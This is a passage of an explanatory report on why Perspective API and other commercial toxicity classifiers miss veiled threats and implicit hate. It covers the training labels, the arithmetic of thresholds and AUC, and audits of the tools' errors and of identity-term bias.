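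Some of the texts came from Jigsaw itself, which had released them for a public competition on unintended bias in toxicity classifiers. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the competition data are almost two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. (ThreatCore gives Wikipedia as their source.) Perspective may well have been trained on some of these comments before the test. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments that Jigsaw used in training, including texts that customers had sent to the service and that partners had shared. In this stage, the model learned to fill in missing stretches of text and was given no labels for abuse.

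Models usually do better on texts they were trained on, so any overlap probably made Perspective's recall look better than it would be on new texts. Overlap could have lowered the measured recall if Jigsaw had also trained the model on the competition's labels and Bruni and colleagues changed some of those labels from non-threat to threat. A model that had learned the original labels would then be marked wrong on those texts.

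### What a scorer learns from the older labels

By ThreatCore's definition, about two-thirds of the 666 texts labelled "threatening" in *Latent Hatred* contain no threat. A threat detector trained on those older labels would learn to flag demands to end immigration as well as real intimidation, and would probably raise false alarms about other harsh political speech.

Testing the detector on labels from the same dataset would hide the fault. A detector that flagged exactly the 213 texts that Bruni and colleagues still count as threats would have a recall of 32% on the original labels. One that flagged all 666 would have a recall of 100%, although 68% of its flags would be wrong under the narrower definition. Published results for threat detectors are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same definition.

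Labels this broad can't explain Perspective's results, because they would lead to false alarms and Perspective raised very few. Its results look more like those of a model whose training labels left threats out. The Civil Comments data show how that can happen without anyone making a mistake. As *"You" Is Not Toxic* explains, the labels record the share of raters who chose each category, and about two-thirds of the comments had exactly four raters. If one rater in four recognises a veiled threat, the comment's threat label is 0.25. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give similar comments a score of about 0.25, which would accurately estimate the share of readers who see a threat but would be too low for a site with a threshold of 0.7 to flag them.

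Perspective's misses can also become labeling errors in other datasets. *AMAQA* has no human labels for threats and counts as threats only the 2,509 messages that Perspective scored above 0.7. If Perspective's recall on Telegram is similar to its recall on ThreatCore, the messages marked as harmless include several explicit threats for each one it caught, and nearly all of the veiled ones. A new detector trained on those labels would learn to classify veiled threats as harmless.

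## Why does a scorer that recognises overt abuse miss the veiled kind?

Perspective learned to predict how crowd workers would label a comment read on its own. This works well for overt abuse, because a slur or a stated intent to kill looks much the same to a rater as to its target. A veiled threat often looks like an ordinary remark to everyone except its target, so raters tend to label it harmless and the model learns to score it low.

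### How Jigsaw trains a model

For the model in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Jigsaw collected comments that customers had sent to the live service, translated them into several languages and had human annotators label them for toxicity. This produced 38 million labelled records, with far more in English than in any other language.

Each comment's label, as in the Civil Comments data, is the share of raters who called it toxic (*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, 2023). Raters could call a comment toxic if it was rude or seemed likely to drive people away, whereas Jigsaw's public definition requires both, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The looser rule should help catch veiled threats, since a politely worded threat can drive someone away. Jigsaw's first public competition for toxicity models also had a separate "threat" label (*How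 AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Scientific American). A failure to ask about threats therefore probably doesn't explain the misses.

After the fill-in-the-gaps stage, which uses ordinary web pages and Jigsaw's private collection of comments, the model trains on the labelled comments. It scores a comment, a formula measures how far the score is from the label, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The larger of Jigsaw's two versions has about 268 million of these numbers.

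The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, but it works on characters instead of whole words. It turns a comment into a score in five steps:

1. It splits the text into bytes, the units in which computers store text (one for each English letter), and converts each byte into a list of 768 numbers.
2. It groups neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four, estimates which block sizes are most useful at each position, and blends them accordingly. In this way it learns its own word fragments and needs no fixed vocabulary.
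3. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and speeds up the later steps.
4. It passes the sequence through 28 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers for every fragment according to the other fragments in the comment. This allows it to treat "kill" differently in "kill time" and "kill him".
5. A final layer converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, or into several scores if the model has to rate several kinds of abuse.

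On Jigsaw's own English test data, this model had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.974 for the version of Perspective then in service. Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages and initially kept the older one for English.

A model like this can consider how the words in a comment relate to each other, rather than only checking them against a list of forbidden words. Its trouble with veiled threats has more to do with its training examples, their labels and the information it receives.

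### What the training rewards

Jigsaw uses cross-entropy loss, which for a comment with label *y* and score *p* is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. If the model can't distinguish between the comments in a group, it gives them all the same score, and their total loss is lowest when that score equals the average of their labels. A well-trained model therefore gives a comment roughly the average label of the training comments that look like it.

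That average is high for "I'm going to kill you", because raters label most such comments as threats, but it can be close to zero for a veiled threat. Imagine a woman on a town planning committee votes against a builder's project. A week later, the builder replies to one of her comments on the local newspaper's website: "Nice to see you still park behind the library. See you Thursday."

The woman knows that the builder has sent her four angry messages since the vote, that she never told him where she parks, and that the committee's next meeting is on Thursday evening. She concludes that he has been watching her and wants her to know it. Perspective receives none of this background, only 64 characters of text that could also have come from a friend.

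Suppose the training data contain 1,000 comments that look like this one to the model, of which 10 are veiled threats. Two in ten raters find something sinister in each of those 10, so their labels are 0.2, and the other 990 have labels of 0. The model's score is the average label, 10 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002. The table shows how this score would change if the raters, the model or both had the background, assuming the background makes the threats unmistakable.

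| | Raters see only the text | Raters also see the background |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives only the text | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Model also receives the background | 0.2 | 1 |

Better labels alone barely help here, because the model still can't separate the 10 threats from the 990 friendly remarks. Giving the background only to the model raises the score to 0.2, still far below any common threshold. This is an extreme case, since many veiled threats contain some clue in their wording, and better labels can help more with those.

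### Too few examples

Researchers can't find veiled abuse with a keyword search, as they can find overt abuse by searching for slurs. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) note that labelling random posts would turn up very little of it. They also suspect that some of the training data annotators labelled harmless contains veiled abuse. A mislabelled threat does more damage than a missing one because it trains the model to give similar texts low scores.

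When Bruni and colleagues built ThreatCore, they found that even datasets labelled for threats contained few veiled ones. Nobody outside Jigsaw can count the veiled threats in Perspective's training data because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the company did not document its data sources or labelling procedures.

Veiled threats are also so rare that a developer comparing models by overall AUC would hardly notice if one got better at detecting them. Suppose that one in 200 toxic comments is a veiled threat, and that a model has an AUC of 0.98 on the other 199 but ranks veiled threats no better than chance. Its overall AUC is 0.978. If it learned to rank every veiled threat above every harmless comment, its overall AUC would rise only to 0.980.

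### What raters overlook

A team from Google and Jigsaw found that raters' answers depend heavily on their instructions. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021) asked raters to sort comments into overtly offensive, covertly offensive and not offensive. In an early version of the task, 43% misclassified "Peter is an idiot", which the team had included as an easy test of overt abuse. The team then added two questions to make raters think about toxic vocabulary and about communities that might find a text derogatory. The error rate on the test comment fell to 5%, but raters still frequently missed stereotypes, identity attacks and veiled threats. Their accuracy improved again after the team added a table of examples.

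The team used the final instructions on news comments that Perspective had scored low but in which earlier raters had seen signs of an identity attack. No more than 40% of the earlier raters had called any one of these comments toxic. Under the new instructions, 38% of all ratings were "covertly offensive" and another 11% were "overtly offensive". Some raters may have found offence where the writer intended none, because they had instructions to look for hidden meanings. But ordinary toxicity labels seem to leave out a good deal of abuse that people can recognise when asked to look for it.

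Using more raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) reports a comment in a public toxicity dataset that described Zionists as occult bloodsuckers who wanted to start a world war. Fifty-four crowd workers gave it an average toxicity rating of only 0.33.

Who the raters are may matter more. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the group a comment discusses give more nuanced ratings than random raters. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that LGBTQ+ participants' odds of labelling a toxic comment as a threat were 1.9 times those of other participants. The survey did not separate veiled threats from open ones, so the difference could be larger or smaller for veiled threats.

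*Critical Perspectives* (2023) also attributes some of these misses to the labelled examples. It presents a benchmark with ten categories of text that fit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity but largely go undetected. One example is a polite message telling people of a certain race that a forum does not admit them. The paper argues that the usual training and test examples reflect a conventional idea of toxicity and neglect harm at the margins. Because the benchmark targets known weaknesses, it doesn't measure how common such misses are on a real site.

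But raters' oversights don't explain every miss. The 2021 survey included a review of 100 comments that participants had rated as much more toxic than Perspective had. Identity attacks against minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them, political messages 17%, adult content 11%, and threats of violence or rape 9%. These were the most extreme disagreements, so the percentages don't describe Perspective's misses in general, and the nine threats may have been overt rather than veiled. Still, participants recognised the harm from the same isolated text that the model scored, so in these cases the text contained enough information and the model had not learned to use it.

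### Words that predict the label

Slurs, insults and violent verbs appear so often in comments with high toxicity labels that a model can score most of its training data correctly by relying on them. The few veiled threats it still gets wrong then add little to the total loss, so training does little to correct them.

Perspective did seem to depend heavily on such words. Of the comments it scored much higher than the survey's participants did, 82% contained profanity that the participants considered harmless. Mihaljević and Steffen give two German examples, translated here. A sentence that called the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79 on TOXICITY and 0.85 on THREAT, while "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13 and 0.15. This is probably because the sentence condemning the Holocaust contains strongly negative language, while the denial uses only neutral words.

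Mihaljević and Steffen found a similar pattern in 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, of which 679 expressed or discussed antisemitism. Median scores for explicit antisemitism ranged from 0.56 to 0.83, depending on the attribute. For encoded antisemitism, which attacks supposed elites through old stereotypes without mentioning Jews, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, a site would miss about a third of the explicit posts and more than half of the posts that used encoded antisemitism or exploited the Holocaust for political comparisons, such as equating pandemic rules with Nazi persecution.

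About a quarter of the 679 posts criticised antisemitism, and these scored higher than the posts that endorsed it, so the medians probably make Perspective look better at detecting antisemitism than it was. On the other hand, the researchers used a broad definition of encoded antisemitism, which could include stories about Bill Gates or the pharmaceutical industry profiting from the pandemic. Some readers would call these conspiracy theories without seeing any reference to Jews.

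### What the model never receives

Perspective scores only the text of a message, so the same words get the same score whether a friend or a stalker sends them. Any threshold will therefore flag both messages or neither, and either result is wrong for one of them. Better labels can't fix this for any system that receives only the text.

In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, Strathern and Pfeffer (2022) compared Perspective with two human annotators. They selected the 5,000 most retweeted tweets from a collection that mentioned the Twitter account of Amber Heard, an actress who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Perspective received only the text of each tweet, while the annotators also looked at the images, opened the links and watched the videos before deciding whether the tweet was explicitly misogynistic, implicitly misogynistic or neither.

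The average TOXICITY score was 0.572 for explicit misogyny, 0.493 for implicit misogyny and 0.193 for the other tweets. Both kinds of misogyny averaged less than 0.7, the threshold that Strathern and Pfeffer describe as Google's recommendation. The averages probably understate the difference between the two kinds because of how they were calculated. The 0.493 matches the simple average of the scores for seven implicit categories, such as sarcasm and distrust, and many tweets in those categories also contained an open insult, which would have raised their scores. Tweets whose misogyny was entirely implicit probably averaged less than 0.493. This fits the researchers' plot of the scores, in which the implicit tweets had more very low scores than very high ones.

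In one of these tweets, the writer calmly thanked Heard for proving that male victims would never be taken seriously. It scored 0.28 on TOXICITY and 0.21 on THREAT. A reader who knows about the dispute can tell the thanks are sarcastic, but the individual words are mostly positive. In another tweet, which scored 0.20, the writer said they would not encourage a daughter or sister to do what Heard had done, and linked to a screenshot for the details.

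Some of the low scores may be reasonable. The categories of implicit misogyny included showing support for Depp and calling Heard the perpetrator, which other readers might see as opinions about the case. The study also provides little evidence about threats. Its closest category, calls for action or violence, had the lowest average score of the four explicit categories (0.504), but it also included demands for prison and boycotts.

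The 501-character limit can cut off more information. Talas and Hutchings discovered the limit and reported it to Google as a bug (*Hacker's Paradise*). The limit may come from the model's design, since Jigsaw trained the character-level transformer on sequences of at most 512 bytes. It matters for long posts whose meaning becomes clear only near the end, but it can't explain misses on short messages like the builder's.

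### Retraining with veiled examples

Han and Tsvetkov tested how much a detector would improve with better labels. They had no access to Perspective's model or training data, so they trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to imitate Perspective's decisions on social media posts. The 12,000 training posts included 2,000 that annotators had found offensive to some group but that Perspective had scored about as low as random Reddit comments. To reproduce Perspective's mistakes, they labelled these 2,000 non-toxic.

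They then took 100 other veiled offences that the substitute was likely to miss and calculated which training posts contributed most to the wrong answers. The 2,000 most influential posts included 961 of the mislabelled offences, compared with about 400 in a random 2,000. They changed the labels in several ways and retrained the model each time.

| Change to the training labels | Veiled offences flagged | Overt offences flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
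|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Correct the 961 mislabelled posts | 37.5% | 98.0% | 2.4% |
| Relabel all 2,000 influential posts as offensive | 51.1% | 99.5% | 12.4% |
| Correct every mislabelled post | 76.0% | 98.2% | 5.2% |

Every row used the same training posts and type of model, so the gains came from the labels. Relabelling all 2,000 posts requires no human review, but it marks more than 1,000 harmless posts as offensive, which probably explains why the model trained on those labels produced the most false alarms.

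Han and Tsvetkov chose the veiled posts for their low scores, so the first row does not estimate Perspective's recall on veiled abuse. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. One in six of their training posts was a veiled offence, far more than in an ordinary comment section, and the offences were things like racist jokes and slights against groups, not threats specifically.

Nario and colleagues had less success with news comments. They used Han and Tsvetkov's approach to select candidates, collected new labels for about 48,000 comments and trained a BERT model on them. On about 2,000 other comments, its AUC for covert toxicity was 0.59, compared with 0.52 for a model trained only on ordinary toxicity labels. The average score of the covertly toxic comments rose from 0.21 to 0.44, but the AUC rose so little that the scores of the other comments had probably risen almost as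 much.

The same model did better on a set of microaggressions (subtle slights against a group) from the corpus Han and Tsvetkov used. Its AUC was 0.78, up from 0.67. But it caught only 18% of the microaggressions at a threshold of 0.5, up from 4%, and 62% at a threshold of 0.3, up from 29%.

Jigsaw tried again in 2022 with the character-level transformer. After further training on the covert toxicity data, it reached an AUC of 0.607, as did a general multilingual model from Google. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.977 for ordinary English comments, because the covert test contains only comments that Perspective had scored low and that earlier raters had disagreed about. Still, 0.607 is not far above chance, and the new design improved on the earlier result by less than 0.02. Unreliable labels may explain part of the low score, since they reduce even a good model's measured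 performance. The retrained models also received each comment without its context, as before, so they could improve only where the wording contained a clue.

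## Do other commercial tools make the same errors, and would a lower threshold repair them?

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial tools in *Lost in Moderation*. All five missed more implicit hate than overt abuse, and Perspective missed the most. Perspective tended to score the hateful texts it missed above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them. A lower threshold would not work for other texts, where Perspective already flags too much or ranks abuse poorly.

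### How the audit worked

The audit compared Perspective with OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the moderation feature of Google's Natural Language API. Google's moderation feature runs on a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and is separate from Perspective, which comes from Google's Jigsaw unit. The auditors sent more than five million queries in all. They measured error rates between March 3 and April 15, 2024, and got consistent results when they repeated the test between June 15 and July 11.

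They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 7,800 | Short, mostly machine-written statements about groups, with implicit hate |
| Civil Comments | 50,000 | Longer reader comments, with overt abuse |
| HateXplain | 14,000 | Short posts written by people, with overt hate |
| SBIC (Social Bias Inference Corpus) | 33,000 | Texts written by people, with implicit hate and stereotypes |

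One ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group. Few of these texts are threats, so the results are only indirect evidence about veiled threats.

Hartmann and colleagues describe all four datasets as balanced, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. They removed any text from ToxiGen and Civil Comments on which annotators disagreed. This excluded the borderline cases and probably made every tool look better than it would on a real site.

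The auditors used each tool's highest score among the categories that suited the dataset. They state a threshold of 0.5 only for a later experiment on individual words, but the error rates they list for it match the main results, so 0.5 almost certainly applies to both. Perspective therefore had a better chance of catching abuse than it did on ThreatCore, where only one attribute counted and the threshold was 0.7.

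### Error rates on implicit hate and overt abuse

| Tool | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: abusive texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% (probably 3.3%) | 33.2% (probably 56.0%) | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
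| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Perspective had the lowest false positive rate on both datasets but the highest false negative rate on ToxiGen, where it was too conservative in flagging text. Amazon's tool had a lower false negative rate than Perspective on both datasets and a higher false positive rate.

Besides how openly they express hate, the two datasets differ in text length and in who wrote the texts, but neither of these differences fully explains the misses. ToxiGen's machine-written texts average 18 words and those in Civil Comments 48, and longer texts may contain more clues. Yet HateXplain's posts are about as short as ToxiGen's, and the five tools missed only 4% to 21% of the hateful ones, although they also flagged far more of the harmless ones. On SBIC, where people wrote the implicit hate, every tool missed a larger share than it did on Civil Comments.

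The Civil Comments results probably overstate Perspective's accuracy, because Jigsaw published that dataset and may have trained the model on it. Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 in Jigsaw's own documentation, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. At the same threshold, it made far more errors of both kinds on Kumar and colleagues' comments from social media. Amazon may have had a similar advantage. Its results were so good that Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected it had trained its tool on the Jigsaw data. They raised this in *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop version of the audit that did not include Perspective.

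Microsoft's weak results are less surprising given that its tool's categories in the audit cover sexual content, offensive language and profanity, but not threats or attacks on a group.

### A probable misprint for OpenAI

The published error rates for OpenAI's tool on ToxiGen don't match its published accuracy. On balanced data, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. Rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the audit reports 70.3%. For the other four tools, the same calculation matches the reported accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points.

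The workshop version lists the same accuracy for OpenAI (labelled AUC), but with a false positive rate of 33.2% and a false negative rate of 56.0%. Those rates don't fit the accuracy either. If the decimal point is misplaced and the false positive rate is 3.32%, the accuracy is 70.3%. The published F1 of 68.1% also fits if it is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, as it appears to be for the other tools. In the 2025 version, someone seems to have swapped the two rates and moved the decimal point in the 56.0%.

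By the corrected rates, OpenAI's tool missed 56% of the implicit hate on ToxiGen, close to the 53% it missed on SBIC. That would make it slightly worse than Amazon's tool at this threshold, although it looks much better by the printed rates.

### Why Google's tool flags so much

On Civil Comments, Google's tool made the opposite error to Perspective. It caught 98.2% of the abuse but also flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. Even on a balanced dataset, its precision was 98.2 ÷ (98.2 + 58.4) = 63%. On ToxiGen, it flagged more than a third of the harmless texts and still missed more than a third of the hateful ones.

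One possible reason is that several of its categories, including religion, politics, health, finance and war, describe topics instead of abuse. If any of these counted towards the highest score, the audit would have treated a harmless sentence about a church as hate speech. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann and colleagues tried several sets of categories and found the same over-flagging each time, which weakens this explanation. They called the result puzzling and did not rule out an error of their own.

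They also suggest that Google may have chosen to be cautious because it assumed moderators would review the flags. A moderator who tends to trust the tool could still remove many harmless comments, and a site that deletes flagged comments automatically would remove over half of its ordinary conversation.

### Where Perspective over-flags

When a dataset is balanced, Perspective's two error rates determine its precision. For every 100 hateful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts, it flagged 24.6 of the hateful ones and 1.2 of the harmless ones, so its precision was 24.6 ÷ 25.8 = 95%. The table applies the same calculation to all four datasets.

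| Dataset | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 95% | 0.829 |
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 96% | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 65% | 0.702 |
| SBIC | 21.8% | 55.0% | 67% | 0.739 |

On HateXplain, Perspective was twice as likely to flag a harmless post as to miss a hateful one. On SBIC, it missed more than half of the hateful texts and flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Perspective's reputation for high precision would be little help to a site with comments like these, since random flagging would be right half the time on a balanced dataset.

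The precision of 65% is probably a little too low. HateXplain's published accuracies don't fit a balanced dataset, but all five fit one in which about 59% of the posts are hateful. Perspective's precision would then be 73%. (The accuracies on SBIC fit less neatly, so the 67% is also approximate.)

All five tools flagged more than 40% of HateXplain's harmless posts, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the dataset. Insults and words for identity groups contributed strongly to Perspective's false alarms there. Some of the flagged posts may be rude without being hateful, and Perspective was right to score those highly under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* argues more generally that when a dataset is labelled for hate speech or offensive language, agreement with its labels shows how closely Perspective tracks that concept, not how well it measures toxicity.

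The auditors' threshold of 0.5, which is below the range Jigsaw advises, also contributes to the false alarms. Lowering it further to catch more implicit hate would add to the false alarms on posts like those in HateXplain, and a site that hosts both kinds of text usually has to choose one threshold for both.

### When a lower threshold helps

A miss can be a threshold failure or a ranking failure. In a threshold failure, the abusive text scores below the threshold but above most harmless texts, so a lower threshold catches it without flagging too many harmless ones. In a ranking failure, the text scores no higher than ordinary harmless texts, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags a large share of them. ThreatCore's results come from a single threshold, so they can't show which failure occurred, but the audit also reports AUC.

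Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC is generally higher than accuracy, and they take this as a sign that poorly set thresholds cause some of the errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because AUC normally exceeds accuracy even at the best threshold. The published figures for Perspective on ToxiGen allow a more direct check.

Imagine drawing one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text at random, many times over:

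1. In 24.6% × 98.8% = 24.3% of pairs, Perspective flagged the hateful text but not the harmless one. The hateful text must have had the higher score.
2. In 75.4% × 98.8% = 74.5% of pairs, it flagged neither.
3. In the remaining 1.2%, it flagged the harmless text, and sometimes the hateful one too. These pairs hardly affect the result.

The AUC of 0.829 means that the hateful text outscored the harmless one in 82.9% of all pairs. Pairs in which Perspective flagged only the hateful text account for 24.3 percentage points, so about 58.5 of the other 58.6 must come from pairs in which it flagged neither. Those pairs make up 74.5% of the total, so a hateful text that Perspective missed still outscored a randomly chosen unflagged harmless text about 78% of the time (58.5 / 74.5). Much of the 75.4% miss rate was therefore due to the threshold.

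The AUC also sets a minimum for how well Perspective could perform at its best threshold. At 0.5, Perspective flagged 24.6% of the hateful texts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, a gap of 23.4 percentage points. If the gap never exceeded *g* at any threshold, the AUC could be at most 1 − (1 − *g*)²/2, so an AUC of 0.829 requires a gap of at least 41 points at some threshold. That threshold must be below 0.5, because Perspective flags at most 24.6% of the hateful texts at higher thresholds. On balanced data, with a gap of that size, Perspective would classify about 71% of the texts correctly, up from 61.6% at 0.5.

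We can't tell from the minimum how many false alarms the better threshold would raise. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of the hateful and harmless texts, after suitable rescaling, form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.829, a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless texts would catch about half of the hateful ones, and a threshold that caught three quarters of the hateful texts would flag a quarter of the harmless ones. So a site could roughly double Perspective's recall on texts like these, but to catch nearly all of them it would have to flag a large part of ordinary conversation.

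The same arithmetic suggests that a lower threshold would help OpenAI's tool and Perspective most, and Microsoft's least. If we use its corrected error rates, OpenAI's tool scored a missed hateful text above an unflagged harmless one in 80% to 82% of pairs. The figure was 65% to 72% for Amazon's tool and 58% to 69% for Microsoft's. These are ranges because AUC doesn't show how the scores of the texts a tool flagged compared with each other.

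The figures suggest that raising the threshold would not fix the false alarms from Google's tool, which come mainly from its failure to rank abusive comments above harmless ones. On Civil Comments, the tool flagged both comments in 57% of pairs of one abusive and one harmless comment. Given the published AUC of 0.674, the abusive comment can have scored higher in only about 46% of those pairs, slightly worse than chance. A higher threshold would therefore, on average, remove flags from abusive comments at least as fast as from harmless ones.

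### When no threshold works

Changing the threshold doesn't help with covert toxicity, because the models rank it poorly. In Jigsaw's own work, even the models retrained for the task had an AUC of only about 0.6. Changing the threshold doesn't help with political incivility either, since Perspective's F1 on the congressional tweets in Gervais, Dye and Chin's study never exceeded 0.33.

That ceiling limits Perspective's precision at any given recall, because of how F1 is calculated:

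F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

At a threshold that caught half of the uncivil tweets, at most about 25% of Perspective's flags could be correct. Lowering the threshold to catch three quarters would reduce that limit to about 21%.

A low F1 doesn't by itself prove that the scores rank tweets in the wrong order, because F1 also depends on how common incivility is. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, so recall is 100% and precision equals the share of tweets that are uncivil. F1 at that threshold was at most 0.33, so no more than about 20% of the tweets can have been uncivil.

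If close to 20% of the tweets were uncivil, a threshold that caught half of them would have flagged at least 38% of the civil tweets, and the scores would be little better than chance. If only 5% were uncivil, the same recall and precision would mean flagging about 8% of the civil tweets. The scores could then rank tweets fairly well, with most of the false alarms due to the rarity of incivility. In both cases, a researcher could not get a reliable count of uncivil tweets by adjusting the threshold.

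An earlier study, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, points to the same mismatch between toxicity and incivility. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of civility and judged the tool inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

### What the missed texts look like

To find out why the tools failed, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that measures how much each word contributes to a score. It hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. A word's SHAP value is its average effect. Testing so many combinations took more than a million queries. The tests of Perspective and Microsoft's tool ran continuously for two weeks because each tool accepted only one query a second.

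Pleasant or neutral words often lowered the scores of hateful texts. For Perspective on ToxiGen, these words included "lucky", "protect" and "greatest". A hateful sentence with such words can score below a harmless sentence without them, and lowering the threshold does not change that order.

Two of the auditors then read a random sample of errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, including 1,086 texts that the datasets labelled hateful but a tool had missed. They used the SHAP values to help assign a reason to each error.

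| Reason for the miss | Perspective | Range across the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate, such as jokes and sarcasm | 24% | 19–28% |
| Hate that resembles a neutral description | 20% | 15–22% |
| Unfamiliar or indirect name for the group | 8% | 8–15% |
| Positive words | 8% | 4–9% |
| Negation | 2% | 2–4% |
| Altered spelling | 2% | 0–3% |
| Coder unsure | 12% | 12–18% |
| Text not hateful in the coder's view | 11% | 7–12% |

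The first four reasons account for 60% of the codes for Perspective, and in all of them the wording contains little that a tool could recognise. Deliberate misspellings, a familiar way to evade word filters, explain very few of the misses. The other tools show a similar pattern, so Perspective's weakness with implicit hate isn't unique to Jigsaw's model. Amazon's tool had the most trouble with unfamiliar names for a group, which caused 15% of its sampled misses.

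The boundaries between these reasons are uncertain. A hateful statement presented as a neutral fact could also count as implicit hate, and the two coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59. That figure excludes texts that either coder was unsure about, so agreement on the whole sample was probably lower. SHAP values show which words moved a score, but not why the model learned to react to them.

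The last two rows of the table affect the miss rates. If 11% of the texts that Perspective missed on ToxiGen were not hateful, its false negative rate on that dataset falls from 75.4% to about 73%. Excluding the uncertain texts as well lowers it to about 70%. The true correction may be larger, because the coders disagreed with the labels more often on ToxiGen than on HateXplain. But even if half of the supposed misses were harmless, Perspective would still have missed about 60% of the hateful texts.

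## Whose harmless speech is wrongly flagged?

A toxicity scorer can have a low false positive rate overall and a high one for a particular group. Suppose a site receives 10,000 harmless comments, and 200 of them contain a word that often appears in abuse, such as a slur the writer uses for themselves. At a threshold of 0.8, the tool flags 80 of those 200 comments and 49 of the other 9,800. Its false positive rate is 1.3% overall but 40% for the 200 comments. Even if the tool flagged all 200, the overall rate would be only 2.5%.

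The best-known studies of this problem date from 2017 to 2021. They describe older models, some of which the researchers built themselves, and later tests confirm only some of their findings.

### Mentions of an identity

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users found Perspective gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned an identity. Scientific American recounts that one user reported a high score for "I am a gay black woman" and a low one for "I am a man". Users found this problem even though Perspective had done well in Jigsaw's first tests and the company had checked its raters' labels for accuracy.

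Jigsaw's researchers traced the problem to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The model they studied was trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). For "heterosexual", the same calculation gives about 6%. A model trained on few harmless uses of "gay" is likely to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

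The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything". On average, the false positive rate for a single identity word differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and by 10 to 11 afterwards. (These averages assume that the published totals cover about 50 words and ten training runs, because the totals are too large for one run.) Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

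An AUC calculated separately for each group can miss this kind of bias. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, comments containing the word "short" scored higher than comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they were toxic. Within each group, toxic comments still outscored harmless ones, so the AUC was 0.93. Combining the groups lowered it to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments outscored toxic "tall" ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues developed more measures that need no threshold and applied them to real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

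Who suffers from the bias depends on how the site uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch found a similar weakness in the live service when it tested 198 phrases for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 0.03. Neither score reaches a common threshold for flagging, but the first is 0.29 higher, so a smaller addition, such as a mild swear word, could push that comment over.

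### Reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a set of 3,728 short sentences to find out which kinds of text hate speech detectors get wrong. The team chose the kinds from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Of the 29 kinds, 11 are harmless but resemble hate speech. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team dropped any whose label was in doubt.

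The December 2020 test of Perspective used the tool's IDENTITY_ATTACK attribute at a threshold of 0.5. The examples below refer to immigrants, one of the seven groups in the test.

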